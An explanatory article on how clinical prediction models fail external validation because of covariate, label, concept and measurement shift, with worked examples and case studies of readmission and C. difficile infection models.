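# Classifying clinical validation failures as covariate, label, prevalence or concept shift

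## The kinds of distribution shift and how they can be told apart

A clinical prediction model uses a patient's hospital records to estimate the probability of an event or diagnosis, such as death within thirty days, sepsis in the next few hours or a tumour on a scan. The features, X, are the model's inputs, such as age, temperature, laboratory results or the pixels of an image. The outcome, Y, is the recorded event or diagnosis that the model predicts. Developers build and check the model on the development data, which are the records of past patients. The target data come from the place or period in which clinicians then use the model.

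Clinical models often perform worse at sites other than the one where they were developed. Lasko, Strobl and Stead (2024), in *Why do probabilistic clinical models fail to transport between sites*, trace the problem back to 1961, when Homer Warner built the first probabilistic model of symptoms and disease, which later failed on data from elsewhere. Bruce and Yarnall, using data from three sites, attributed the failure to differences in conditional probabilities. In the 1970s, Alvan Feinstein objected that the accuracy, prevalence and even definitions of clinical observations varied between sites. Any of these differences could make a model fail, and each would need a different fix.

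### What external validation measures

A failure usually appears in external validation, which tests the finished model on data collected separately from the development data, at another site or in a later period. *A Unified Framework on Generalizability of Clinical Prediction Models* (Wan, Caffo and Vedula, 2022) describes the two properties that this test typically covers, discrimination and calibration. Discrimination is the model's ability to separate patients who have the outcome from patients who do not. It is commonly measured by the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that the model ranks a random patient with the outcome above a random patient without it. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. Calibration is agreement between predicted risks and observed outcome rates. For example, 40% of the patients to whom the model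 assigns a 40% risk should have the outcome.

A model's discrimination can hold while its calibration fails, or the reverse. The AUROC measures discrimination and depends only on the order of the predictions, so halving every patient's predicted risk would leave the AUROC unchanged but make a well-calibrated model underestimate risk.

### Two ways to split the same data

Everything a model could learn from features and outcomes lies in their joint distribution P(X,Y), the frequency of every combination of the two. Probability theory offers two ways to write it:

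P(X,Y) = P(X) × P(Y|X) = P(Y) × P(X|Y)

A prediction model estimates risk, P(Y|X), which is the probability of the outcome given the features. P(X|Y) is the frequency of each set of features among patients with the outcome and among patients without it.

Under covariate shift, P(X) changes while P(Y|X) stays the same. For example, the new hospital sees older patients, but a patient with given features has the same risk as before. Under label shift, P(Y) changes while P(X|Y) stays the same, as when a disease becomes more common but presents the same way. Under concept shift, P(Y|X) changes, so patients with the same recorded features have a different risk. *A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare* (Butler, Riley and colleagues, 2026) lists another shift, in which P(X|Y) changes while P(Y) stays the same, as when different imaging equipment makes the same pathology look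 different. This usually changes P(Y|X) too, in which case it counts as concept shift.

Covariate shift leaves the true risk at each X unchanged. But real models only approximate these risks, and *Shift Happens* (2021) notes that such models can perform worse when P(X) changes. Their errors may occur among patients who were rare in development and are common at the new hospital. Wan and colleagues give the example of a model developed in adults and evaluated in children.

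### The same names for different things

The literature does not use these definitions consistently. In *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification*, Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues (2012) found that some authors used "concept shift" for any change in the joint distribution, and that one pair defined covariate shift as a change in P(Y|X), the reverse of the usual meaning. Under their own definitions, covariate shift occurs only in problems where the features cause the outcome, and prior probability shift (their term for label shift) only where the outcome causes the features, as a disease causes symptoms. They also require P(X) to stay fixed under concept shift when the features cause the outcome.

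By 2026 the definitions by factor, without the causal condition, look fairly standard in health AI. Fernández-Narro, Ferri and colleagues (2026), in *dashi*, a software library for measuring shift, treat them as well established. Some medical papers still use others. Chen, Joshi and colleagues (2021), in *Probabilistic Machine Learning for Healthcare*, call a change in P(Y|X) "label shift". Wan and colleagues let P(Y|X) vary under covariate shift. They also report the older condition for prior probability shift as an unchanged P(Y|X), but Moreno-Torres and colleagues require an unchanged P(X|Y). Clinical statisticians have their own terms, such as case-mix shift, event rate shift and predictor–outcome association shift in the simulation study *Comparison of Methods for Incorporating Related Data When Developing Clinical Prediction Models*.

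Wan and colleagues allow P(Y|X) to change under covariate shift because of what they found when they compared people referred to a sleep clinic with the general population. Matching the two groups on measured characteristics did not equalise prediction performance, because nobody measures everything that leads doctors to refer a patient. This seems right about hospitals, but under such a definition, classifying a failure as covariate shift no longer shows whether a change in the mix of patients explains it. From here on, covariate shift therefore means that P(X) changes while P(Y|X) stays the same. Concept shift means any change in P(Y|X), whether or not P(X) also changes.

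| Term | Meaning | Other names in use |
|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | The distribution of features changes; the risk for given features stays the same | Case-mix shift, population drift |
| Label shift | The outcome rate changes; the features of patients with the outcome, and of patients without it, stay the same | Prior shift, prior probability shift, prevalence shift, target shift |
| Concept shift | The risk for given features changes | Concept drift, predictor–outcome association shift; "label shift" in Chen and colleagues |
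| Prevalence change | The observed outcome rate differs, whatever the cause | |
| Outcome-definition shift | The rule that decides which patients count as having the outcome changes; usually a concept shift in the recorded data | |
| Measurement shift | The same patients would yield different recorded features, because the device, software or data extraction changed | Domain shift |

### One doubled outcome rate, three explanations

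Suppose a model predicts an outcome from one feature, whether the patient has fever. In the development data, 20% of patients have fever. The risk of the outcome is 30% with fever and 5% without, so the outcome rate is 0.2 × 30% + 0.8 × 5% = 10%. The model has learned both risks exactly. At a new hospital, the outcome rate is 20%.

So far we know only that the prevalence has changed, and several kinds of shift can produce that. The share of patients with fever may have risen to 60%, with the risk of disease unchanged both for patients with fever and for those without. The disease may be twice as common but cause fever as often as before. Or 20% of patients may still have fever, but the risk is now 60% for them and 10% for the rest.

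| | Development | Covariate shift | Label shift | Concept shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with fever | 20% | 60% | 24.4% | 20% |
| Risk with fever | 30% | 30% | 49.1% | 60% |
| Risk without fever | 5% | 5% | 10.6% | 10% |
| Fever among patients with the outcome | 60% | 90% | 60% | 60% |
| Fever among patients without it | 15.6% | 52.5% | 15.6% | 10% |
| Outcome rate | 10% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
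| Average risk that the old model predicts | 10% | 20% | 11.1% | 10% |
| AUROC of the old model | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.72 | 0.75 |

The bottom rows show why the AUROC alone can mislead. It falls under covariate shift although every predicted risk is still correct, and it rises under concept shift although the model predicts only half of the outcomes that occur.

The label-shift risks follow from Bayes' theorem, most simply in odds, where a probability p has odds p/(1 − p). For any features x:

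odds of the outcome given x = [P(x|Y=1) / P(x|Y=0)] × [P(Y=1) / P(Y=0)]

The left bracket compares how often the features occur in patients with and without the outcome, and by definition it does not change under label shift. The right bracket, the prior odds, rises from 10/90 (1/9) to 20/80 (1/4), a factor of 2.25. Every patient's odds therefore rise by the same factor. With fever, the odds rise from 30/70 = 0.429 to 0.964, which gives a risk of 0.964/1.964 = 49.1%. Without fever, they rise from 5/95 = 0.0526 to 0.118, which gives a risk of 10.6%.

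Sipka, Sulc and Matas (2021), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Prior-Shift Adaptation*, derive the same correction for any number of outcome classes. It multiplies each predicted probability by the ratio of the new class rate to the old one, then rescales the probabilities to sum to one. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) applies it to clinical scores and adds that the correction does not change the size of a score's error in log odds. In a logistic regression, the whole correction consists of adding ln 2.25, about 0.81, to the intercept.

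Label shift changes P(Y|X), so it is strictly a special case of concept shift. It has a separate name because the new outcome rate alone is enough to correct the model.

This correction can make predictions worse if its assumption is wrong. At the covariate-shift hospital, the original predicted risks were already correct, so multiplying the odds by 2.25 would raise the average prediction to 34%, even though only 20% of patients have the outcome.

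Before any outcomes come in, a hospital cannot choose between the explanations from the features alone. More generally, unlabelled target data cannot distinguish between joint distributions that share the same feature distribution (Tasche, 2023). Suppose the new hospital knows only that 24.4% of its patients have fever. That figure is fully consistent with both label shift, which would make the outcome rate 20%, and covariate shift, which would make it 0.244 × 30% + 0.756 × 5%, or 11.1%.

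Sipka and colleagues compare several methods for estimating a new outcome rate from unlabelled patients, but these methods assume label shift. At the hospital where 60% of patients have fever, that assumption would imply an outcome rate of 100% instead of the true 20%, because 60% of development patients with the outcome had fever.

### An order of questions

A model can fail external validation without any distribution shift, so the first step is to consider other explanations. Lasko and colleagues divide the sources of transport failure into experimental ones, such as overfitting and leakage, which developers control, and inherent ones, which come from the way clinical data arise.

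An overfit model relies partly on chance patterns in its training records. It does badly even on new patients from the same hospital, so testing it on records the developers held back will expose the problem. Leakage, where the training data contain information that won't exist when the model is used, is harder to catch. For instance, the features used to predict sepsis may include antibiotics that a doctor started to treat it. Records held back from the same database contain the same leak, so a leaky model can pass its internal test and then fail in use, just as a model would under shift. Finding a leak requires checking when each feature entered the record and whether any patient's data appear in both the training and test sets. The developers of CheXNet, a chest X-ray model, first split their data by image rather than by patient. Lasko and colleagues add that the model still failed at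 other sites after this was corrected, so finding a leak does not rule out a shift.

Sampling error can change a model's measured performance even when nothing is wrong. Wan and colleagues simulated 10,000 training patients and 1,000 test sets from the same source, and the models' measured error followed a bell curve across the test sets. Sampling error is larger in small audits. If the true outcome rate is still 10% and a hospital checks 50 patients, there is about a 6% chance that it will find nine or more outcomes, an apparent rate of at least 18%.

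The next step, before comparing any distributions, is to check definitions and recording, because a mismatch in either can look like a change in the patients. Two hospitals may both use LOINC, a standard code system for laboratory tests, but give equivalent tests different codes. If a model reads only one of the codes, the other hospital's patients will appear never to have had the test. The question a model was built to answer can also differ from the one it is used to answer. Lasko and colleagues discuss a 1997 model that estimated the chance of surviving pneumonia under usual inpatient care. Its developers wanted to use it to decide who could safely go home, but it rated patients with asthma as low-risk because hospitals tended to send them straight to intensive care.

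Subtler differences lie in which tests doctors order and when. *Prediction of Survival Outcomes under Clinical Presence Shift* (2025) treats these as a separate kind of shift, and shows that they alter both the distribution of the observed features and the relation between those features and the outcome. Fernández-Narro and colleagues, by contrast, give changing laboratory protocols as an example of covariate shift. The 2025 analysis looks safer. If doctors measure lactate only in patients who look ill, a missing value suggests lower risk. Once everybody gets the test, values are missing for other reasons, so the risk associated with a missing value changes.

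Comparing P(X) is worthwhile only after that, and it needs no outcomes. The comparison will nearly always find a difference. *Evaluating deep learning sepsis prediction models in ICUs under distribution shift* compared 48 features across three intensive-care databases. In each pair of databases, between 18 and 29 features differed with high statistical significance in all of mean, variance, minimum and maximum. Differences are so common that finding one does little to explain why a model failed, and in a large database even a trivial difference can be significant. It is more useful to measure how large each difference is and how much the feature matters to the model. *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm*, a study of a risk model at the US Veterans Health Administration, measured each change as a standardised mean difference (the gap between two means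 in units of standard deviation) and considered it alongside the feature's weight in the model. The weight matters because, as *General OOD detection via model-aware and subspace-aware variable priority* explains, a patient can be unusual in features that hardly affect the prediction.

The comparison of P(Y|X) comes last because it requires outcomes from the target. If fever is the only feature, analysts need to compare only two risks, one for patients with fever and one for patients without. With fifty features, almost no two patients match, so analysts usually compare outcome rates among patients who received the same predicted risk. This test is weaker because patients with the same prediction can differ in their true risks if the model is imperfect, and a new mix of such patients changes the observed rate without any concept shift.

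The same outcomes also allow a comparison of P(X|Y), which *dashi* supports. Under label shift, P(X|Y) stays the same, and checking this requires comparing patients with the outcome and patients without it. In the fever example, 60% of patients with the outcome have fever under both label shift and concept shift, so the two differ only among patients without the outcome. Methods that divide a performance drop among the kinds of shift, which researchers have applied to hospital readmission models, also need outcomes from the target.

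### Why types mix, and why a type is not a cause

In 2012 Moreno-Torres and colleagues mentioned simultaneous changes in both factors only for completeness. They thought such changes were rarer than the pure types and impossible to solve. Butler and colleagues hold that joint shifts are "more common than not in healthcare". Neither group gives a count of cases, but the later claim fits better with how hospitals produce data, since a single event can easily change several factors at once.

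A change in measurement can alter both P(X) and P(Y|X) even when the patients are the same. Suppose 20% of development patients have a fever, and the risk is 30% with fever and 5% without. A new hospital has identical patients, but its thermometer reads high and records a fever in a quarter of those without one. Recorded fever rises to 40%, and the risk among patients with recorded fever falls to 17.5% because half of them have no fever. Importance weighting, the standard repair for covariate shift, counts each development patient in proportion to how much more common such patients are in the target data. Here it would count the feverish development patients twice and still estimate the risk with recorded fever at 30%. Butler and colleagues open their paper with a similar fictional hospital, where different monitors have degraded a sepsis model and the correct solution is to calibrate the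 measurements.

Unrecorded factors can also change the risk associated with a recorded predictor. Suppose half of the feverish patients in the development data have a bacterial infection with a 50% risk and half have a viral one with a 10% risk, so the average risk with fever is 30%. If three-quarters of the feverish patients at the new hospital have the bacterial infection, the average rises to 40%, even though the risk for each infection is unchanged. *Robustifying and Selecting Cohort-Appropriate Prognostic Models under Distributional Shifts* (2026), a study of the recurrence of colorectal cancer after it has spread to the liver, lists unrecorded genomic alterations and differing standards of care among the sources of concept shift.

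The type of shift also depends on which features the model uses. Lasko and colleagues point out that, strictly, sites differ in the prevalence of a disease's causes, and the disease and its effects vary as a result. Suppose a population grows older, age makes a disease more common, and fever depends on age only through that disease. This is label shift for a model that uses fever alone, but covariate shift for one that uses both age and fever, because a patient of a given age and temperature has the same risk as before. Many clinical models use both causes and effects as features, and a real change then rarely leaves either P(Y|X) or P(X|Y) completely unchanged.

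Butler and colleagues therefore sort shifts a second time, by where they originate. At the population level, the patients differ, for example when a model developed on hospital admissions is used in primary care, where people come earlier in the course of their disease. The second level covers exposure, selection and observation: how institutions treat patients, which patients enter the data, and how staff record them. Examples include a clinic that relies on self-reported weight and height, and a more sensitive diagnostic tool that moves patients between disease stages without any change in their health. At the definition level, the meaning of the data changes. COVID-19 did not have its own ICD-10 diagnosis code until April 2020, and earlier cases were recorded as pneumonia or acute respiratory distress syndrome. Butler and colleagues present these levels as a heuristic and allow them to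 overlap. Nobody seems to know how much each source contributes in practice; Lasko and colleagues were unaware of any experiment that had measured even the balance between experimental and inherent sources.

The statistical type of a shift and its level of origin are separate findings, and the concept-shift column of the fever table shows why both matter. Its risks, 60% and 10%, are double those in development. The new hospital may count milder events as outcomes and so record twice as many. It may lack a treatment that the development hospital had. Or its patients, with and without fever, may be sicker in ways that no feature captures. Each explanation would produce the same column, and a model refitted to local data would correctly predict 60% and 10% in every case. But if the new hospital is only counting milder events, a patient with fever is in no more danger there than at the development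 hospital, and a clinician who acted on the higher number would be responding to a difference in how outcomes are counted. The features and outcomes can't show which explanation is true, so someone has to check the two hospitals' coding rules, treatment records and referral patterns.

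## Readmission models: how much of a performance drop each shift explains

Hospitals use readmission models to predict which patients will have an unplanned return, usually within 30 days of discharge, so that staff can offer them extra help. Researchers at the University of California, San Francisco and their collaborators examined how much covariate shift and concept shift each contributed to the loss of accuracy in two such models. One model had lost accuracy when used on a different group of patients at the same hospital. The other had lost accuracy at a different hospital, where the apparent covariate shift turned out to be largely a data error.

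### Two drops in accuracy

In *A hierarchical decomposition for explaining ML performance discrepancies*, Feng, Singh and colleagues (2024) used records from a large US safety-net hospital, which treats patients regardless of their ability to pay. They trained a model on 18,873 patients from the general patient population, with 4 demographic variables and 16 diagnosis codes as features. They then tested it on 3,750 other general patients and on 3,750 patients diagnosed with heart failure. Its accuracy in predicting whether patients would be readmitted was 70% for the general patients and 53% for those with heart failure. The researchers attribute the drop mainly to covariate shift.

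In *Who experiences large model decay and why?*, Singh, Xia and colleagues (2025) trained a model on heart failure patients at an academic hospital and applied it to heart failure patients at a safety-net hospital. The model used 27 features, mostly laboratory results and demographics. (The main text describes it as gradient-boosted trees and the appendix as a random forest.) The comparison covered 7,468 patients at the academic hospital and 6,515 at the safety-net hospital. Accuracy fell by 6.1 points on average, but by 15.4 points in a subgroup that made up 41.8% of the safety-net patients. Since 0.418 × 15.4 is 6.4, this subgroup could account for roughly the whole average drop, with little change in accuracy for the other patients.

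Accuracy is a crude measure for such a rare outcome. The readmission rate was 12.4% at the academic hospital and 18.5% at the safety-net hospital. A model that never predicted readmission would be right for 87.6% of patients at the first and 81.5% at the second, a fall of 6.1 points, which equals the real model's average drop. The match may be a coincidence, but a model that predicts readmission only when the risk exceeds 50% will do so for few of these patients, so its accuracy will mostly follow the outcome rate. The average drop may therefore reflect little more than a change in prevalence, which any of the shifts could have produced.

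### Splitting the drop into three terms

These calculations are easiest to understand through a simpler method, DISDE (Distribution Shift Decomposition), from *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky, 2023). DISDE starts with the conditional risk R(x), the model's average loss among patients with features x. If the loss is 1 for a wrong prediction and 0 for a right one, R(x) is the share of those patients for whom the model is wrong. "Risk" here means the model's risk of error, not the patient's risk of readmission.

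The model's overall error is the average of R(x) over all patients. It can rise through covariate shift, when the target has more patients of the kinds for whom the model already made many errors. It can also rise through concept shift, when the model makes more errors among patients with the same features because their outcomes have changed. To separate the two effects, an analyst changes the mix of patients while holding R(x) fixed, then changes R(x) while holding the mix fixed.

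The difficulty is that R(x) can only be compared between hospitals for patients whom both hospitals have. Cai and colleagues therefore construct a shared distribution, an artificial mix that gives most weight to patients common in both datasets and none to patients who appear in only one. If d(x) and t(x) are the frequencies of features x in the development and target data, the shared frequency is proportional to:

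d(x) × t(x) / [d(x) + t(x)]

Other formulas would also work, and Cai and colleagues found that their conclusions were not very sensitive to the choice.

Now write D for development, T for target and S for shared. The subscript on E shows which patients to average over, and the subscript on R shows which hospital's error rates to use. The total change in error, E_T[R_T] − E_D[R_D], is the sum of three terms:

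1. E_S[R_D] − E_D[R_D], covariate shift from the development patients to the shared ones
2. E_S[R_T] − E_S[R_D], concept shift among the shared patients
3. E_T[R_T] − E_S[R_T], covariate shift from the shared patients to the target ones

Suppose the only feature is the number of hospital admissions in the past year.

| Earlier admissions | Development patients | Target patients | Shared mix | Error rate, development | Error rate, target |
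|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 30% | 50% | 10% | 10% |
| One or two | 40% | 40% | 50% | 30% | 40% |
| Three or more | 0% | 30% | 0% | Unknown | 50% |

For patients with no earlier admissions, the formula gives 0.6 × 0.3 / 0.9 = 0.2. For patients with one or two it gives 0.4 × 0.4 / 0.8, also 0.2, and for patients with three or more it gives zero. The shared mix is therefore half and half. The four averages follow:

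- E_D[R_D] = 0.6 × 10% + 0.4 × 30% = 18%
- E_S[R_D] = 0.5 × 10% + 0.5 × 30% = 20%
- E_S[R_T] = 0.5 × 10% + 0.5 × 40% = 25%
- E_T[R_T] = 0.3 × 10% + 0.4 × 40% + 0.3 × 50% = 34%

The error rose by 16 points. Two points came from a higher share of patients whose outcomes were already hard to predict, five from a changed relationship between features and outcomes, and nine mostly from kinds of patients the development hospital never saw.

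Such a table is not possible with 27 features, so Cai and colleagues get the weights from a second model. They pool the two datasets and train this classifier to predict, from the features alone, which dataset each patient came from. The example has 100 patients from each hospital. Of the 90 patients with no earlier admissions, 30 are target patients, so the classifier gives each of the 90 a one-third probability of coming from the target. It gives patients with one or two earlier admissions a probability of one half, and patients with three or more a probability of one.

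Each development patient then counts in proportion to the probability of being a target patient. The 60 with no admissions count as 60 × 1/3 = 20, and the 40 with one or two count as 40 × 1/2 = 20. Each target patient counts in proportion to the probability of being a development patient, which gives 30 × 2/3 = 20, 40 × 1/2 = 20 and 30 × 0 = 0. Both datasets now have the shared mix. The analyst averages the model's actual errors with these weights, without estimating R(x) for each combination of features. A further adjustment corrects for any difference in the datasets' sizes.

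Cai and colleagues tested the method on census data with shifts they had created themselves, so they knew the right answer. They trained a model to predict employment using only people aged 25 or under, then applied it to the general population. The third term accounted for most of the lost accuracy, and training on more people of all ages raised accuracy from 66% to 73%. When the training data over-represented young people but still included older ones, the first term grew, and reweighting the existing records was enough to raise accuracy from 69% to 80%. Knowing which of the two covariate terms is larger can therefore help in choosing a repair, although Cai and colleagues warn that the exact split between them is somewhat arbitrary.

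### Which diagnoses mattered

Feng and colleagues start from the development data rather than a shared distribution, and replace one part at a time with its counterpart from the target data: first the demographics, then the diagnoses given the demographics, then the outcomes given both. They re-estimate the model's accuracy after each replacement. They attribute the combined change in accuracy from replacing the demographics and diagnoses to covariate shift, and the change from replacing the outcomes to concept shift.

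A hospital that knows covariate shift dominates still needs to know what to investigate. Feng and colleagues first compared means, the usual approach, and found that nearly every variable differed significantly between general and heart-failure patients. They then estimated how much each diagnosis contributed to the change in accuracy.

To do this, they imagine that only some diagnoses, a set s, change to their frequencies in the heart-failure group, while the remaining diagnoses depend on those in s as they did in the development data. Within each demographic group, they compare the resulting change in error, Δ_s, with the change when all the diagnoses shift, Δ_all. The score for the set is:

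v(s) = 1 − E[(Δ_s − Δ_all)²] / E[Δ_all²]

The averages are over the target patients. A score of 1 means the diagnoses in s reproduce the whole pattern of changes across demographic groups, while a score of 0 means they do no better than assuming no change.

Diagnoses tend to occur together, so a diagnosis may add a lot to the score alone but little once others are in the set. Feng and colleagues handle this with Shapley values, which average a variable's added score over all the sets it could join. If diagnosis A alone scores 0.8, diagnosis B alone 0.4 and both together 1, then A adds 0.8 when it comes first and 0.6 when it comes second, for an average of 0.7. B gets the remaining 0.3. Sixteen diagnoses have 65,536 possible sets, so the method samples them.

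Two diagnoses contributed the most: "drug-induced or toxic-related condition" and "mental and substance use disorder in remission". Most of the others contributed little or nothing. Clinicians at the hospital gave a plausible reason. Substance use is a major cause of heart failure there, and over 80% of its heart-failure patients report current or past use. The confidence intervals were too wide to tell which of the two contributed more.

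The evidence for covariate shift is reasonable in this case. Both groups came from the same hospital's records, so a difference in software or data extraction is less likely, and the leading diagnoses fit what the clinicians know about their patients. But Feng and colleagues tested revised models on simulated data and a separate insurance example, while for readmission they only diagnosed the problem. Retraining the model on reweighted general patients would have been a useful check.

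A small concept-shift term also does not prove that P(Y|X) stayed the same, because the term measures only the effect on accuracy. Suppose a model predicts readmission for half of the patients, and every patient's true risk rises by 10 percentage points. The model's error rate rises by 10 points among patients predicted to stay out of hospital and falls by 10 points among those predicted to return. These changes cancel, so the term is zero even though every patient's risk has changed. This could matter here because Feng and colleagues trained the model with extra weight on the rarer outcome, which makes it predict readmission more often.

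### Testing for an affected subgroup

Opposite changes like these cancel in an average but remain visible in subgroups. Singh and colleagues built their method, SHIFT, around this fact. It replaces estimates of average contributions with a series of yes-or-no tests, which need less data.

The analyst first chooses the smallest subgroup and the smallest drop in accuracy worth detecting. For readmission, Singh and colleagues chose 5% of patients and 2 percentage points. One test checks whether covariate shift has lowered accuracy by more than 2 points in any subgroup of at least that size, and a second test does the same for concept shift.

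The performance drop in a subgroup due to concept shift is the average of R_T(x) − R_D(x) over its target patients. The drop due to covariate shift is the average of R_D(x) over the subgroup's target patients minus the average over its development patients. The covariate shift calculation detects changes in the mix of patients within the subgroup. For example, a subgroup of patients with several emergency visits may have a larger share with very many visits in the target data.

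Nobody can check every possible subgroup, and the worst of many will look bad by chance. Singh and colleagues therefore use half of the data to choose a candidate subgroup and the other half to test it. For concept shift, the candidate subgroup is the patients whose estimated error rate has risen by more than 2 points.

If a test finds an affected subgroup, SHIFT runs a further round of tests to look for the variables responsible. These tests reverse the usual logic by starting from the assumption that a change in one variable, or one small set of variables, explains the drop in every subgroup. SHIFT flags the variable or set if the data do not contradict this assumption. With enough data, it will flag a correct explanation among the candidates at least 95% of the time. It can also flag wrong explanations, particularly in small datasets, so a flagged variable needs further investigation.

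The insurance example suggests how much such leads depend on the analysis. Both papers studied models that predict public health insurance and were moved from Nebraska to Louisiana. Feng and colleagues found mainly concept shift, with income as the most important variable. Singh and colleagues found both kinds of shift and flagged demographics as an explanation for each. The samples and variables differed somewhat, and Feng and colleagues treated age, sex and race as a baseline that their method does not rank. Even so, an analyst who read only one paper would have investigated either income or demographics first, depending on the paper.

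### The emergency visits

For the two-hospital readmission model, SHIFT found subgroups affected by covariate shift and by concept shift. The top variable for both was the number of emergency department encounters, which was also the model's most important feature. It scored 0.50 on SHAP, a common measure of how much a feature moves a model's predictions, compared with 0.23 for haemoglobin and no more than about 0.03 for any other feature.

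Singh and colleagues note that when one variable is flagged for both shifts, its definition may have changed. They checked how each hospital had prepared its data and found that the encounters feature had been extracted differently. Like the thermometer that read high in the earlier example, such a difference can change both P(X) and P(Y|X) and so trigger both tests. For example, if one hospital counted every emergency visit and the other counted only visits that led to admission, counts would be lower at the second hospital, and a patient with a count of two there would probably be sicker than a patient with the same count at the first.

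After the researchers corrected the extraction, the covariate test no longer showed a significant drop in any subgroup. The apparent covariate shift was, at least in large part, a measurement shift caused by an error in a database query. Reweighting or retraining the model would have adapted it to that error.

This is stronger evidence than a decomposition alone can give, because the researchers changed the suspected cause and saw the result change. It is still incomplete, because a non-significant test does not show that the drop fell to zero. Singh and colleagues also report the corrected result only for the covariate test, so the concept shift may remain.

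Their appendix describes the large drop among patients with many emergency encounters as expected, because people use emergency departments for very different reasons at safety-net and academic hospitals. This explanation is clinically sensible and may be partly true, but anyone convinced by it would have had no reason to check the extraction code. The substance-use explanation in the single-hospital case is also an interpretation made after the result, although the 80% figure gives it some independent support.

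Even a correctly extracted feature can mean different things at different hospitals. CLAI's *Diagnostic Signal Decay and the Signal Fidelity Index* (2025), a web article from Massachusetts General Hospital, gives the example of a dementia code. Brain imaging and a specialist's assessment may support the diagnosis at a major academic centre, while a doctor at a rural hospital may enter the same code during a rushed emergency visit. Comparing the extraction queries would not reveal this difference.

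### Where the split depends on the analyst

The size of each term depends on the order in which the analyst makes the replacements. For example, suppose a model serves two groups of patients, one easy to predict and one hard. In development, 80% of patients are easy and 20% hard, with error rates of 10% and 20%. In the target, 20% are easy and 80% hard, with error rates of 10% and 40%. Total error rises 22 points, from 12% to 34%.

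| Method | Covariate shift | Concept shift |
|---|---|---|
| Change the patients first | 6 points | 16 points |
| Change the error rates first | 18 points | 4 points |
| Go through the shared distribution | 12 points | 10 points |

All three rows are arithmetically correct. They differ in how they assign 12 points that arise only because two changes happened together. The share of hard patients rose by 60 points, and the error rate in that group rose by 20. Changing the patients first assigns all 12 points to concept shift, while changing the error rates first assigns them all to covariate shift. In this example, the shared distribution splits them equally.

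Feng et al. and Singh et al. both change the patients first. If the joint effect in the single-hospital case was positive, as it is here, reversing the order would have assigned even more of the drop to covariate shift. If it was negative, reversing the order would have weakened the finding.

DISDE counts the effect of patients who appear only in the target as covariate shift, but some of it may be concept shift. In the earlier example, the model was wrong for 50% of patients with three or more admissions. The development hospital had no such patients, so nobody knows how often the model would have been wrong about them there. If it would have been wrong for 30% of them, then 20 points of their error rate, or 6 points of the overall drop, came from concept shift. The methods of Feng and colleagues and Singh and colleagues assume that every kind of target patient also occurs in development.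 Where this assumption fails, an analyst can exclude the unmatched patients, but the model may do worst on them.

All these methods also need outcomes from the target. Cai and colleagues designed theirs for users who have enough labelled target records to evaluate a model but too few to train a new one. Outcomes for 30-day readmission are available a month after discharge, but the number of patients can still be a constraint, since Singh and colleagues recommend looking only for subgroups with at least 100 people.

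Label shift is harder to detect in these analyses because they divide the data into P(X) and P(Y|X), and label shift changes both. Under pure label shift, the rise in readmissions from 12.4% to 18.5% would multiply every patient's odds of readmission by 1.6. Both SHIFT tests could then be positive, and both might well flag a strong predictor such as emergency visits. Cai and colleagues note that their method can be run with Y in place of X to look for label shift. Feng and colleagues leave label shift to future work.

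### When a missing feature looks like concept shift

Unrecorded factors, such as the type of infection in the earlier fever example, can make a change in the patient mix look like concept shift. Cai and colleagues demonstrate this with a model that predicts employment, trained in West Virginia and applied in Maryland, from which they deliberately omitted education. People in Maryland tend to be more educated, and education affects employment, so people with the same recorded features had different chances of having a job in the two states. Accuracy fell from 70% in West Virginia to 61% in Maryland, and the decomposition attributed much of the drop to concept shift.

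Cai and colleagues raised the model's accuracy in Maryland to 70% by adding education to the West Virginia data and retraining on it, without using any training data from Maryland. Much of the apparent concept shift was therefore due to a difference between the two states' populations.

The single-hospital readmission model used no laboratory results. The two-hospital model had laboratory results but no diagnosis codes. Neither model included housing or help at home, which could easily differ between an academic hospital's patients and a safety-net hospital's. Those differences could appear as concept shift, and so could differences in how completely each hospital's records capture readmissions elsewhere. Feng and colleagues list omitted predictors, measurement error, differing outcome definitions and a real difference in how the features relate to the outcome among the possible reasons for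 a large concept-shift term. If the concept shift in the two-hospital case remained after the correction, any of these could be the cause.

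## An infection risk model moved from stored records to live data

The readmission model received differently extracted data when it moved to a second hospital, but this can also happen to a model within the hospital that built it. Developers usually train a model on a research database, where staff have had weeks or years to complete and correct each record. Once in use, the model receives whatever data the hospital's systems hold that day. *Mind the Performance Gap* (Ötles, Oh and colleagues, 2021) measured how much this difference affected an infection risk model at the University of Michigan's hospital, separately from the effect of a year's change in patients and care.

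The model predicts which adult inpatients will test positive for *Clostridioides difficile*, a bacterium that causes severe diarrhoea and spreads within hospitals. To focus on infections acquired in hospital, the researchers excluded stays shorter than three days and patients who tested positive in the two weeks before admission or the first two days of their stay. They trained a logistic regression on 175,934 stays from 2013 to 2017. It uses 8,070 yes-or-no features, mostly medications, diagnoses, ward locations and laboratory results, and gives each patient a new score every day.

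### The same stays, scored twice

From July 2020 to June 2021, the researchers ran the model on live data from 26,864 stays. Only they saw the scores, so the predictions could not influence treatment. They also extracted the same stays from the research database and scored them again. With the results from the previous year's stored records, they had three sets of results.

| | Stored records, 2019–20 | Stored records, 2020–21 | Live data, 2020–21 |
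|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital stays | 25,341 | 26,864 | 26,864 |
| Infections | 157 | 188 | 188 |
| AUROC (95% interval) | 0.778 (0.744–0.815) | 0.783 (0.755–0.815) | 0.767 (0.737–0.801) |
| Brier score (95% interval) | 0.163 (0.161–0.165) | 0.186 (0.184–0.188) | 0.189 (0.186–0.191) |

The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, which is 1 for an infection and 0 for none. Lower scores are better, and the score depends on both calibration and discrimination.

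Ötles and colleagues call the difference between the first two columns temporal shift, meaning changes in patients and clinical practice. The difference between the last two is infrastructure shift, meaning differences in how the two systems extract and process data. For the AUROC, the subtraction is:

- temporal shift: 0.778 − 0.783 = −0.005
- infrastructure shift: 0.783 − 0.767 = 0.016
- total drop: 0.778 − 0.767 = 0.011

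On stored records, the model's AUROC was slightly higher in the second year than in the first, so the move to live data accounts for more than the whole drop. The Brier score shows the opposite pattern, worsening by 0.023 between the years and by only 0.003 between the two systems. The paper's abstract attributes the performance gap primarily to infrastructure shift, which is true only of the AUROC.

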